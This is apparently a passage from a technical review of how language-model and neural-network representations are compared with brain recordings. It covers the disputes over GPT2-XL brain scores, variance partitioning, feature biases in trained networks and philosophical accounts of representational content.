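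*High-level visual representations in the human brain* applies this kind of test to brain responses, comparing activity in visual areas with language-model embeddings of image captions. In every area tested, embeddings of whole captions matched the brain data significantly better than averages of word embeddings, whether the word embeddings came from the language model, GloVe or a similar method. The relations between words therefore seem to matter. But a whole-caption embedding can also reflect the caption's length, which averaging largely removes, so the advantage may not come entirely from meaning.

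### A baseline that contains no words

Much of the dispute about brain scores concerns a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise allowed. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, is organised around predicting the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, so they suggested that the design of these networks is itself brain-like.

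Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets, concentrating on the Pereira dataset, in which people in an fMRI scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. It has two experiments, one with 384 sentences and nine participants, and the other with 243 sentences and six participants. A regression predicted each voxel's response to each sentence and was scored on held-out sentences.

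Earlier studies chose the held-out sentences at random, so the training data often contained other sentences from the same passage. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other for reasons that need not involve language, so a model can score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar activations.

To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that records only which sentences are neighbours. Suppose there are two passages of two sentences each. The first passage's sentences have the features (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0, 0), and the second's have (0, 0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5, 1). If a voxel's response to the first sentence is 2 above average, the smallest weights that reproduce it are 1.6 and 0.8 on the first two features. The prediction for the second sentence is then 0.5 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 above average, which is close to its neighbour's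 response. If the whole first passage is held out, the first two features are zero in every training sentence, so their weights stay at zero and the baseline predicts only the average.

With random splits, this baseline outscored GPT2-XL in both experiments. Feghhi and colleagues calculated the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the baseline also explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of GPT2-XL's unique variance to the variance it explains when used alone. (In the running example, the semantic model explained 0.160 when used alone and 0.016 uniquely, so the visual model also explained 90% of that 0.160.) The wordless baseline also explained 82% of GPT2-XL's explained variance in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

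The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with random splits, but the middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. Researchers who used random splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore have chosen one that scored among the worst on held-out passages.

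The shared variance may still be related to language, despite the baseline. Neighbouring sentences in a passage also share a topic, so they may evoke similar responses because of their meaning. The random splits make it impossible to tell whether the similarity comes from meaning or from something unrelated to language.

### What remains for context in each dataset

For the rest of their analysis, Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories. On the Pereira data, sentence length and position predicted brain responses better than an untrained GPT2-XL did. Length and position accounted for 98% of the variance the untrained model explained in the first experiment and all of it in the second. Adding the untrained model to them did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel after correction for the number of tests. The untrained model's score is therefore weak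 evidence that the design of the network resembles the brain.

For the trained GPT2-XL, they added features to the baseline one step at a time. Static word embeddings give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Sense embeddings distinguish between a word's meanings, such as the two meanings of "mouse". They computed the features for sentence structure by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different words. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the baseline accounted for after each step.

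| Baseline | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The table shows that little of GPT2-XL's score requires words to be understood in context. The score may still reflect meaning, because static embeddings carry a good deal of it. After controlling for length, position and static embeddings, only 19% of GPT2-XL's explained variance remained in the first experiment and 10% in the second, and word senses and sentence structure accounted for part of that. GPT2-XL alone explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two experiments, with no correction for the noise ceiling.

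The order of the steps matters here too. Length and position came first, so their share includes all the variance they have in common with the word embeddings.

In the Fedorenko dataset, five people read 52 eight-word sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded their responses. With random splits, the wordless baseline did 92% as well as GPT2-XL and accounted for 57% of GPT2-XL's explained variance. This share is smaller than in the first Pereira experiment, perhaps because responses recorded by electrodes depend less on what came just before than fMRI responses do. With whole sentences held out, word position alone accounted for 82% of the trained GPT2-XL's explained variance, and adding the untrained model did not significantly increase that share.

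The third dataset, named after Blank, contains fMRI responses from five people who listened to eight stories. With random splits, the wordless baseline explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant, after correction for multiple tests. So the model's earlier success on these recordings came from how the data were split.

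### The larger reanalysis and the replies

The same group, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They used three ways of combining tokens and merged the low-level properties, positional signals and word rate, into one baseline. On the Pereira data, this baseline and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. The baseline alone accounted for over 80% on the Fedorenko data and nearly all on the Blank data. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the Blank regions. Three other language models gave similar results.

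On the Blank data, GPT2-XL scored slightly above zero across the five participants, with a p-value of about 0.03. The earlier analysis tested each region separately and found nothing, so these results need not conflict. The scores were close to zero, where Hadidi and colleagues warn that the share of explained variance becomes unstable because the calculation divides by a very small number. They also attribute much of the score to the beginnings of the stories, where the fMRI signal changes steadily whatever the story is about.

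The reanalysis also tested the main claim from 2021, that models better at predicting the next word are better at predicting brain activity. With contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, the correlation was significant in all three datasets when static word embeddings were included, but not among only the models that use context. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the correlation came from the gap between static embeddings and the models that use context.

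The method of combining tokens also changed the ranking of models. Unidirectional models such as GPT2-XL use only earlier words as context, while bidirectional models also use later ones. When the last token represented the whole sentence, unidirectional models scored significantly higher in 51% of comparisons on the Pereira data. Summing or averaging the tokens reduced this to under 10%. The last token in these sentences is always a full stop, which apparently put bidirectional models at a disadvantage.

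Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses language models to study the brain, reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepted that random splits undermine the 2021 results but objected to any wider conclusion. The datasets were small and their sentences often artificial. Other groups had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger datasets, including fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and most studies he checked had split their data properly. He added that the chosen voxels respond strongly to all sentences, which might favour simple baselines over models that track differences in meaning.

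Nastase also found two technical problems in the preprint. It normalised the predictors using all the data, which leaks information from the held-out data into the training data, and it set each voxel's negative scores to zero, which could hide poor predictions. The published paper normalises within the training data and sets only participants' average scores to zero if they are negative. It also lists the choice of voxels as a limitation.

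The article's conclusion is also more cautious than the preprint's. The abstract of the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, described connections found on the three datasets as "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". In the article, Hadidi and colleagues limit their claims to those datasets and say that many studies avoid the problems. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets used random splits. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

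In a separate analysis, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reached a more negative conclusion, finding that none of the tested language-model representations met a set of criteria for alignment and attributing the apparent successes to control variables. This conclusion also applies only to the results Jia analysed.

### Whether position is a confound

The dispute is partly about whether to control for position. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the original researchers linked this rise to building the sentence's meaning. If they are right, controlling for position removes some of the effect that studies of meaning are meant to measure. Hadidi and colleagues accept that positional signals may predict brain responses because of linguistic content, because the brain represents position itself, or both.

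In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) set the positional encodings of 19 language models to zero and measured their brain scores on 243 sentences from the Pereira data. The scores fell by up to 0.4, which he interprets as evidence that positional information is important for alignment. But a model that scored well only because it encoded position would show the same drop. For the models that predict the next word, Parra also averaged across tokens, which mixes in the average of the position codes, and that average depends on sentence length. The models were never trained without positional encodings, so removing them may have damaged their activations more generally.

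In his other control, Parra tested models with a similar design trained on protein sequences instead of language, and the match to the brain disappeared. These models also encode position, so position alone is not enough to produce a high score. The comparison does not show how much of the language models' score comes from position, because Parra represented a sentence in this type of model by one special token, which may carry little information about length.

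Sentences that mean similar things at different positions, or different things at the same position, would help to separate the effects of meaning and position. The three datasets were not designed for this. On the Pereira data, positional signals and word rate accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained and over 80% of the variance that a model of sentence structure explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to determining which linguistic features drive the brain scores.

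### Sparse features in GPT-2 XL

Two variance partitioning analyses from 2026 use a larger set of recordings, made while people listened to hours of spoken stories. Nastase had recommended this dataset, and Feghhi and colleagues had suggested that simple and complex features might differ more on such data.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* analyses brain responses from eight people who each heard 27 stories. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Here, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the words that activated it most, and two annotators checked a sample. The researchers then predicted brain responses from the features, holding out whole stories. The table shows the variance explained at layer 24 of GPT2-XL.

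| Type of feature | Alone | Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, such as physical objects or emotions | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Syntactic, such as words that begin a relative clause | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Linked to how predictable the next word is | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Lexical, such as the ending "-ment" | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| All together | 0.092 | |

On their own, the semantic features account for 88% of the explained variance (0.081/0.092), but only 52% (0.048/0.092) is unique to them. The first figure includes what they share with the other features, and the second excludes it. The difference of 0.033 could be due to the semantic features or to the others. If there is no suppression, the semantic share lies between the two figures.

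There is probably some suppression, however. Subtracting all the unique variances from 0.092 leaves 0.026 of shared variance, less than the 0.033 that the semantic features supposedly share with the others. This is possible only if the other types together explain more than the sum of what they explain separately. Together they would have to explain 0.092 − 0.048 = 0.044, but their separate figures add up to only 0.027.

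Other figures in the paper are also slightly inconsistent. A model fitted only to the non-semantic features had a correlation of 0.189 with the brain responses, or about 0.036 when squared. Subtracting this from the full 0.092 would give the semantic features a unique variance of 0.056. The Shapley values add up to 0.083 instead of 0.092. The semantic features are well ahead in every calculation, but their exact share is uncertain.

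The zero for lexical features means that features for the surface form of words predicted nothing at this layer. The analysis did not test word rate, length, frequency or position, because all five types consist of GPT2-XL's own features and none of them measures those properties. The semantic features can reflect word rate as well as meaning, because more word-level activations add up when more words fall within a scan. A random selection with as many features as the semantic set reached a correlation of 0.198, which squares to 0.039, over 40% of the full model's explained variance. Some of that may come from semantic features in the random selection, and some may come from properties that many features share, such as word rate.

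The researchers controlled for word frequency, length and position when they used the semantic features to predict how long people take to read each word. The features still improved the predictions, so they contain information beyond those properties. But the reading times came from different people and texts than the brain data, so this result does not show how much frequency, length and position contributed to the brain scores.

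### LLaMA2-7B against rated properties

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) compares a language model with SCRIBE, a human-readable description of meaning that scores each content word on 65 properties, such as colour, motion and pleasantness. Four language models assign the scores from the word and its surrounding text. The scores reach 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling estimated from human ratings. The brain data came from seven people listening to stories, with nine stories used for fitting and one for testing.

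The middle layer of LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039 of the variance in brain responses, SCRIBE explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039 after rounding. They shared 0.028, or 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained. LLaMA2-7B uniquely explained 0.011, while SCRIBE uniquely explained only 0.0007, though this was positive in all seven people. The model therefore explained nearly all the variance that SCRIBE's ratings did.

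LLaMA2-7B had 256 to 512 preceding words as context and SCRIBE had only ten, so some of LLaMA2-7B's unique variance may reflect its longer context. Two of the four models that produced the SCRIBE scores belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B. Kolling and Toneva argue that the shared variance probably reflects meaning because of the agreement with human ratings, but they cannot rule out a contribution specific to language models.

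Removing the 20 most important properties one at a time reduced the shared variance by amounts that add up to 17%, while removing them together reduced it by 27%. A property can seem unimportant when it is removed alone because the correlated properties that remain can make up for it.

The partition had no separate predictor for word rate, although the paper's appendix shows that word rate affects the SCRIBE scores. The average correlation between two properties was 0.08 across individual words and 0.22 after the scores were summed within each scan. Removing the number of content words lowered the second figure to 0.07. Word rate thus makes unrelated properties rise and fall together. LLaMA2-7B's activations can also carry word rate, so variance explained by word rate can appear in the shared part. If word rate explained 0.010 of the variance and both representations captured it, up to 0.010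 of the shared 0.028 might have nothing to do with meaning. Adding word rate to the regression as a third predictor would measure this directly.

Rahimi and colleagues included such a predictor in their variance partitioning. Their baseline contained the sound spectrum, loudness and word rate of the stories. They compared it with scores for how much each of the previous ten words contributed to a model's next prediction. Across 150 fMRI recordings, the scores explained unique variance beyond the baseline. But their match with the brain was strongest in the first cortical areas to process sound, where meaning is not the most obvious explanation. The baseline also left out word position, which strongly affected the contributions in the models' final layers. It would need to include position to test whether the unique variance reflects how a model uses context or just where each word stands.

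## From the best-fitting model to a claim about content

Suppose a semantic model explains unique variance in the geometry of a network's layer. The result holds for new stimuli, and the researchers chose stimuli for which meaning and appearance are nearly uncorrelated. They would now like to write that the layer represents meaning. This content attribution follows only if five premises are true:

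1. The semantic model explains unique variance in this geometry.
2. No untested rival would explain that variance.
3. The model's matrix measures meaning, as its name implies.
4. The structure that dominates the geometry is what the network encodes and uses.
5. Encoding that structure in this way is enough to represent meaning.

The regression supports claims only about unique variance, and even there suppression or a noisy control can make a model appear to explain the activations when it has no connection with the network. A property missing from the analysis, like the planted pixel, can produce the same distances. The matrix may also have a misleading name, as when a "visual" matrix from a late network layer mostly reflects category. Better measurements, more competing models and controlled stimuli reduce these doubts.

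They don't help with the last two premises. Even with a perfect measure of meaning and a complete list of rivals, the researchers would know only how the layer arranges its responses, not whether the rest of the network relies on that arrangement or whether relying on it amounts to representing meaning.

### What a layer contains and what the network uses

Schütt and colleagues point out that a distance matrix captures the information available to any linear readout. But the next layer of a network applies only one set of weights, which may ignore the most prominent structure. In the two-unit layer from the example with the cat, dog, hammer and wrench, only the first unit separates animals from tools. If its outgoing weights are all zero, later layers make no use of category, yet the category matrix still correlates at 0.87 with this layer's distances.

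Even when the network uses both units, the size of their activations can be arbitrary. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Dividing such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 has no effect on the rest of the network. Doing this to the first unit changes the four activation pairs to (0, 0), (0, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 3). The correlation between the category matrix and the layer's distances falls from 0.87 to −0.44, although the network's output is the same for every input.

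The same gap between available and used information affects studies that train a classifier to read a property from brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the usual inference the "decoder's dictum", which holds that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content. For example, in the experiments described next, a linear classifier could read a simple feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

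### Why easy features dominate

Nobody would normally disconnect or rescale units by hand, so it matters whether ordinary training produces similar distortions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 numbers were irrelevant. By the end of training, the networks got both features right for every new list.

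To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, they predicted each unit's activation from the feature's value and calculated the explained variance. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. The variance it explained kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. They also reduced the layer to the few directions along which its activations varied most. With two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it could only guess the hard one until they kept at least four.

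Squared distances exaggerate differences in how strongly features affect a layer's activations. Suppose the easy feature changes one unit's activation by 4 and the hard feature changes another's by 1. A difference in the easy feature then adds 16 to the squared distance between two stimuli, and a difference in the hard feature adds 1. With many stimuli and independent features, the two features' candidate matrices are nearly uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the easy feature contributes 16² = 256 times as much variance as the hard one. The easy feature's matrix correlates at 0.998 with the layer's squared distances, while the hard feature's matrix correlates at 0.06 and uniquely explains 0.4% of the variance. A linear readout can still recover both features perfectly.

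This makes negative results especially unreliable. A model that explains 0.4% of the variance in noise-free activations would explain nothing detectable in a brain recording, and a researcher who concluded that the system does not compute the hard feature would have missed half of what it computes. Lampinen and colleagues speculate that if brains also represent simple features more strongly, explaining most of the variance in brain responses may not be much of an achievement. They expect the same bias in sparse autoencoders, the method used to find interpretable features in GPT2-XL, because training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations favours whatever varies most.

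The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Suppose three networks each compute one easy and one hard feature, with the same sizes as above. The second network shares only the hard feature with the first, and the third shares only the easy one. Although the first network has exactly one feature in common with each of the others, its squared distances correlate at 1/257 (0.004) with those of the second and at 256/257 (0.996) with those of the third.

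Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in trained networks. They trained networks on different pairs of features, with five random starting points for each pair, and correlated the networks' distance matrices. Some networks looked more similar to networks that computed entirely different features than to others that computed the same ones. For example, two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The results were similar when they replaced Euclidean distance with a measure based on the angle between responses.

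The order of learning explains part of the gap between the easy and hard features. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, so the relevant activity may not line up with the feature itself. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs.

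The variance a feature explains also depends on things that have even less to do with its importance. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier explained more variance. For simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more of the variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because a feature with more possible values needs more separate outputs.

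These biases vary, so researchers cannot correct for them by discounting easy features by a fixed amount. Ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest property of the images, over shape. ResNets, whose connections let information skip layers, favoured shape, although they learned it most slowly. With three objects in each image and only two possible answers per property, both types of network favoured colour and texture. Randomly switching off units during training slightly reversed the bias towards easy features in some fully trained networks, depending on the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights).

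A feature's prominence affects what another system learns from the layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The layer's geometry may therefore be a fair guide to what a later learner would learn from it, even though it is a poor guide to what the original network computes.

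### When similarity follows function

Rescaling the unit is one of a family of changes that alter the geometry but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out this family exactly for the simplest case, a linear network with two layers of weights. The network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get its activations, then multiplies these by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

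Replacing W₁ with QW₁ generally changes the similarities between activations. If the columns of X are the inputs, the similarity matrix is XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X before the replacement and XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X after it. These are generally equal only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which means that Q only rotates or reflects the activations. The choice of Q leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that placed a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still assigned each item to its correct position in a hierarchy.

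The freedom disappears if the network must also keep its total squared weights as small as possible. Suppose a network has to reproduce two inputs unchanged. It can multiply the first by *a* on the way in and 1/*a* on the way out, and the second by *b* and 1/*b*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the first input dominates the geometry, and the squared weights sum to 16 + 1/16 + 1 + 1 ≈ 18.1. The sum is smallest, at 4, when *a* and *b* are both 1 and the two inputs contribute equally. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks generally, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared activations and squared outgoing weights also share a similarity matrix, though usually a different one.

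They then moved networks at random through the solutions and computed RSA scores as they went. Scores between networks without such constraints fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between economical networks stayed constant, though two networks that were economical in different ways did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects similar function only when constraints force a unique similarity matrix. Fitted linear maps, the basis of brain scores, had a similar problem, because how well one network predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution, not on whether the two computed the same function.

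Robustness to noise in the weights would push a network towards an economical solution. An error in an outgoing weight changes the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and an error in an incoming weight changes it in proportion to the outgoing weights that pass it on. Small activations and small outgoing weights therefore limit the effect of these errors, and the solutions that keep both small are the ones with a unique similarity matrix. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not favour these solutions, because both depend only on the overall map from input to output.

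Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also made changes that preserved the output exactly, such as rescaling units or adding units with no outgoing connections. These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when the researchers added noise to the weights.

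These results show which geometries are possible, not how often training produces them. The digit network's geometry already reflected the task before the researchers interfered with the network, and they acknowledge that gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour economical solutions. This gives some support for inferring function from the geometry of trained networks. But the proofs cover only linear networks, which can't compute whether a sum is odd, so they don't rule out the bias towards easy features. Even a unique similarity matrix may not reflect the task alone, because in the solutions with the smallest weights it also reflects the statistics of the inputs.

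### Four neurons and an arbitrary offset

Training can also leave the geometry undetermined. A single offset φ, the preferred direction of the first neuron, describes the four direction-sensitive neurons of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth. The similarity between two stimuli is the sum of the products of the neurons' responses to them. For stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity matrix is

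| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | ρ | 0 | ρ |
| 90° | ρ | 1 | ρ | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | ρ | 1 | ρ |
| 270° | ρ | 0 | ρ | 1 |

where ρ = sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 at φ = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 45 degrees.

A readout can recover the stimulus's direction for any offset φ by multiplying each neuron's response by an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction and adding the results. With φ = 45 degrees, for example, a stimulus at 0 degrees excites the neurons at 45 and 315 degrees by 0.71 each. The scaled arrows add up to (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0), which points in the stimulus's direction.

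The offset affects which candidate model fits. A model of circular order predicts a distance of 1 between neighbouring stimuli and 2 between opposite ones. At 45 degrees, the squared distances in the layer are 2 − 2ρ between neighbours and 2 between opposites, so the model fits them exactly. At 0 degrees, all six squared distances are 2, which leaves no variance for any model to explain. A researcher would conclude that only one of the networks encodes the order of the directions. Testing stimuli between the four directions would reveal some circular structure in both networks, but their geometries would still differ. Centred kernel alignment between the two four-stimulus matrices is only about 0.82.

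Removing the similarity of the inputs, as Cui and colleagues do, does not help. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are 90 degrees apart and −1 if they are opposite. The best-fitting multiple of the matrix of these similarities is 0.5, whatever the offset. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 on the diagonal, ρ for neighbours and 0.5 for opposite stimuli, so the remainder varies with the offset as much as before. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the same holds for any symmetry that leaves the similarities between the inputs unchanged, because the method always subtracts the same matrix.

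They looked for the effect in 1,000 networks, each trained separately to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among the networks with 15 active units, the offset correlated at 0.76 with the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart, but only at 0.03 with the reconstruction error. The further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA score (correlation −0.91). The networks therefore did the task about equally well, but a similarity analysis would have rated some pairs as much more alike than others.

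The effect shrinks quickly with more neurons. If each neuron still responds to half of the circle, the range over which the normalised similarity of stimuli 90 degrees apart can vary is 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But the effect does not shrink this way if the neurons also respond to narrower ranges. A large layer can also behave like a small one. In one simulation with 15 neurons, training lined up their preferred directions until only four distinct ones were left. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

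The argument also requires a task that treats all directions alike. Recognising whether a picture is upright does not, so a change of offset could affect performance. Large vision models learn from mostly upright photographs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the geometries of three such models varied with the starting angle, but they do not claim that the different geometries were equivalent. They also stress that the variation is not always a nuisance. A researcher who wants to know whether each neuron responds to one direction or to a mixture would want a method that detects it.

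### What changing the activations can add

Researchers can test whether a network uses part of its geometry by changing its activations and observing the output. Lampinen and colleagues did this with a network that computed an easy and a hard feature. They calculated the difference between the activations their regression predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations, or subtracted them, for every test stimulus.

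Pushing the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about the easy feature for every stimulus and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Pushing along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, except that extremely large pushes also disturbed the easy answers. Each feature therefore completely controlled its own output, although the easy feature explained far more variance. The hard feature needed a smaller push because its two values were closer together in the activations.

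The same test would reveal the disconnected unit in the example with the animals and tools. Adding 4 to the first unit's activation moves the cat from (0, 0) to the hammer's position at (4, 0) in the measured geometry, but the output stays the same.

To find out which property a direction tracks, one has to change the stimulus as well as intervene on the activations. In one of the pixel-trained networks from Dujmović and colleagues, moving the activations from those typical of a cat picture to those typical of a ship picture would very probably change the answer from "cat" to "ship". This would confirm that the network uses the direction, but a researcher who had never noticed the pixel would describe the direction as the difference between cats and ships. Changing the stimulus as well can link a specific property to the behaviour. For example, if removing an animal's fur moves the activations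 along a certain direction, and pushing them the same way without altering the picture changes the answer, the two experiments together connect fur to the behaviour.

A push can also produce activations that no real input would cause, and the network's reaction to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Parra's removal of positional encodings from language models has this weakness. Lampinen and colleagues made the features in their experiment independent, so the features' directions were easy to separate. But in ordinary photographs, the average difference between animals and tools includes fur, faces, limbs and background, so a push along it changes all of them together.

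Researchers can overwrite any activation in an artificial network but not in a human brain, so claims that a brain area uses the information reflected in its representational geometry usually have to rest on weaker evidence.

### Two views of what gives a state its content

Even if interventions show that a network uses the structure, whether the network represents meaning, animals or shape depends on what representing something requires. Dujmović and colleagues contrast two philosophical answers. According to externalism, the content of an internal state depends on its relation to things in the outside world, so neurons that respond when an edge moves in a particular direction represent moving edges because of that link. According to holism, content depends on how a system's states relate to one another, so the response to a cat represents a cat because it lies close to the response to a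 dog and far from the response to a hammer. Word embeddings rest on a similar idea, since they define a word by the words around it.

Externalists and holists disagree about a pixel-trained network whose geometry matches that of a brain area. An externalist would say that the network's states are about the position of a pixel and the brain area's are about some feature of the objects, so their contents differ even though their distances match. On this view, researchers would have to investigate what in the world drives each system's responses to find its content. For a holist, the match in distances is itself a match in content, so the step from geometry to content needs no further evidence.

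Dujmović and colleagues think most neuroscientists and psychologists implicitly take the externalist view, because they want to know which features of the world a system processes, for example whether it recognises objects by their surfaces or their shapes. They add that holists should worry too, because the match depends on the test images. Without the pixel, the network's geometry no longer resembles that of the brain area. A holist would have to say either that the two systems share content for some pictures but not others, or that only the geometry of responses to every possible stimulus counts, which no experiment can measure.

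Holism has another difficulty that the rectangle of animals and tools makes visible. Exchange the cat with the wrench and the dog with the hammer, and every distance stays the same: 3 along the short sides, 4 along the long sides and 5 across. Nothing in the distances shows which corner belongs to the cat. RSA avoids the problem because the researcher labels each row with the stimulus that caused the response. That label records a relation to the outside world, so anyone who reads "cat" from a dissimilarity matrix has already relied on the kind of link that externalists emphasise. (A large, irregular set of stimuli would have few such symmetries, and a holist could reply that real minds are never that simple.)

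The neurons with different offsets are also awkward for holists. The networks support the same judgements of direction, but the relations among states differ from one network to the other, so a strict holist has to say that the networks differ in content. An externalist can say that both networks represent the direction of the stimulus, since the responses of both track it.

Externalism has its own problem of choosing among properties that occur together. The response to a photograph of a cat depends on the cat's outline, fur and face, all of which usually go with being an animal, so a link to the world is not specific enough to fix one content. Controlled stimuli help because they separate these properties and show which one the responses follow, but two readings can remain. In the study by Bracci and colleagues, the ventral temporal cortex grouped a cow-shaped mug with a cow. The same distances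 are predicted whether the area represents animal appearance and is right about the mug, or represents living animals and is wrong about it.

People in the scanner could still report that the mug was not alive, which is some evidence for the appearance reading that Bracci and colleagues adopt. This is not decisive, because one part of the brain can be wrong while the person knows better, as when two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. To choose between the readings, we would need to know how the rest of the brain uses the area's responses, for example whether people start to act as they would towards a live animal before they correct themselves.

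A third position combines the two views by requiring relations among internal states to mirror relations among things in the world. This comes closest to the idea behind RSA, but a geometry usually mirrors several things. In the hierarchical version of the pixel experiment, the distances followed both pixel positions and the differences between animals and objects. Something else has to determine which of these the network's states are about. The most likely candidates are what causes the responses and how the network uses them, and a distance matrix shows neither.

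Lampinen and colleagues note that most philosophical accounts define representation partly by its causal role in a computation. On these accounts, interventions provide evidence about content as well as use, but a complete account must also say what the states are about.

Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, is more optimistic about the method. She argues that newer methods of analysis, including RSA, give some access to the structure of neural representations. This is her reply to critics who say that brain imaging shows where things happen in the brain but not how, and so cannot inform questions about representation. But she calls the recorded patterns "proxy vehicles". A vehicle is the physical state that carries a content, and a pattern of blood oxygen across voxels only stands in for the neural activity that would be the real vehicle. In an artificial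 network, researchers record the activations themselves, so this caution matters less, but it is still difficult to assign a content to the vehicle.

### The comparative conclusion

In *Resolving ambiguities of MVPA using explicit models of representation*, Naselaris and Kay (2015) recommend that researchers design and test explicit models of what a brain area represents, instead of testing generally whether patterns of brain activity contain information. They think explicit models can identify the specific representations in brain activity. An explicit model makes the claim clearer because the researcher commits to particular features before the comparison begins. But a good fit does not show whether the network uses those features, whether an untested model would fit as well, or which theory of content would justify the word "represents".

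The results support the claim that, for these stimuli and this distance measure, the semantic model predicts part of the layer's geometry that the rival models in the regression do not. Adding a better visual model could remove this unique variance, even with the same network and data. A different distance measure can also change a model's unique share, and so can different stimuli, as happened in the scene judgements that Groen and colleagues reanalysed.

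Jozwik and colleagues' comparison of two networks with human labels is enough to reject the hypothesis that the networks' layers completely describe the late visual areas, whatever those areas represent. It does not establish that the areas represent object categories.
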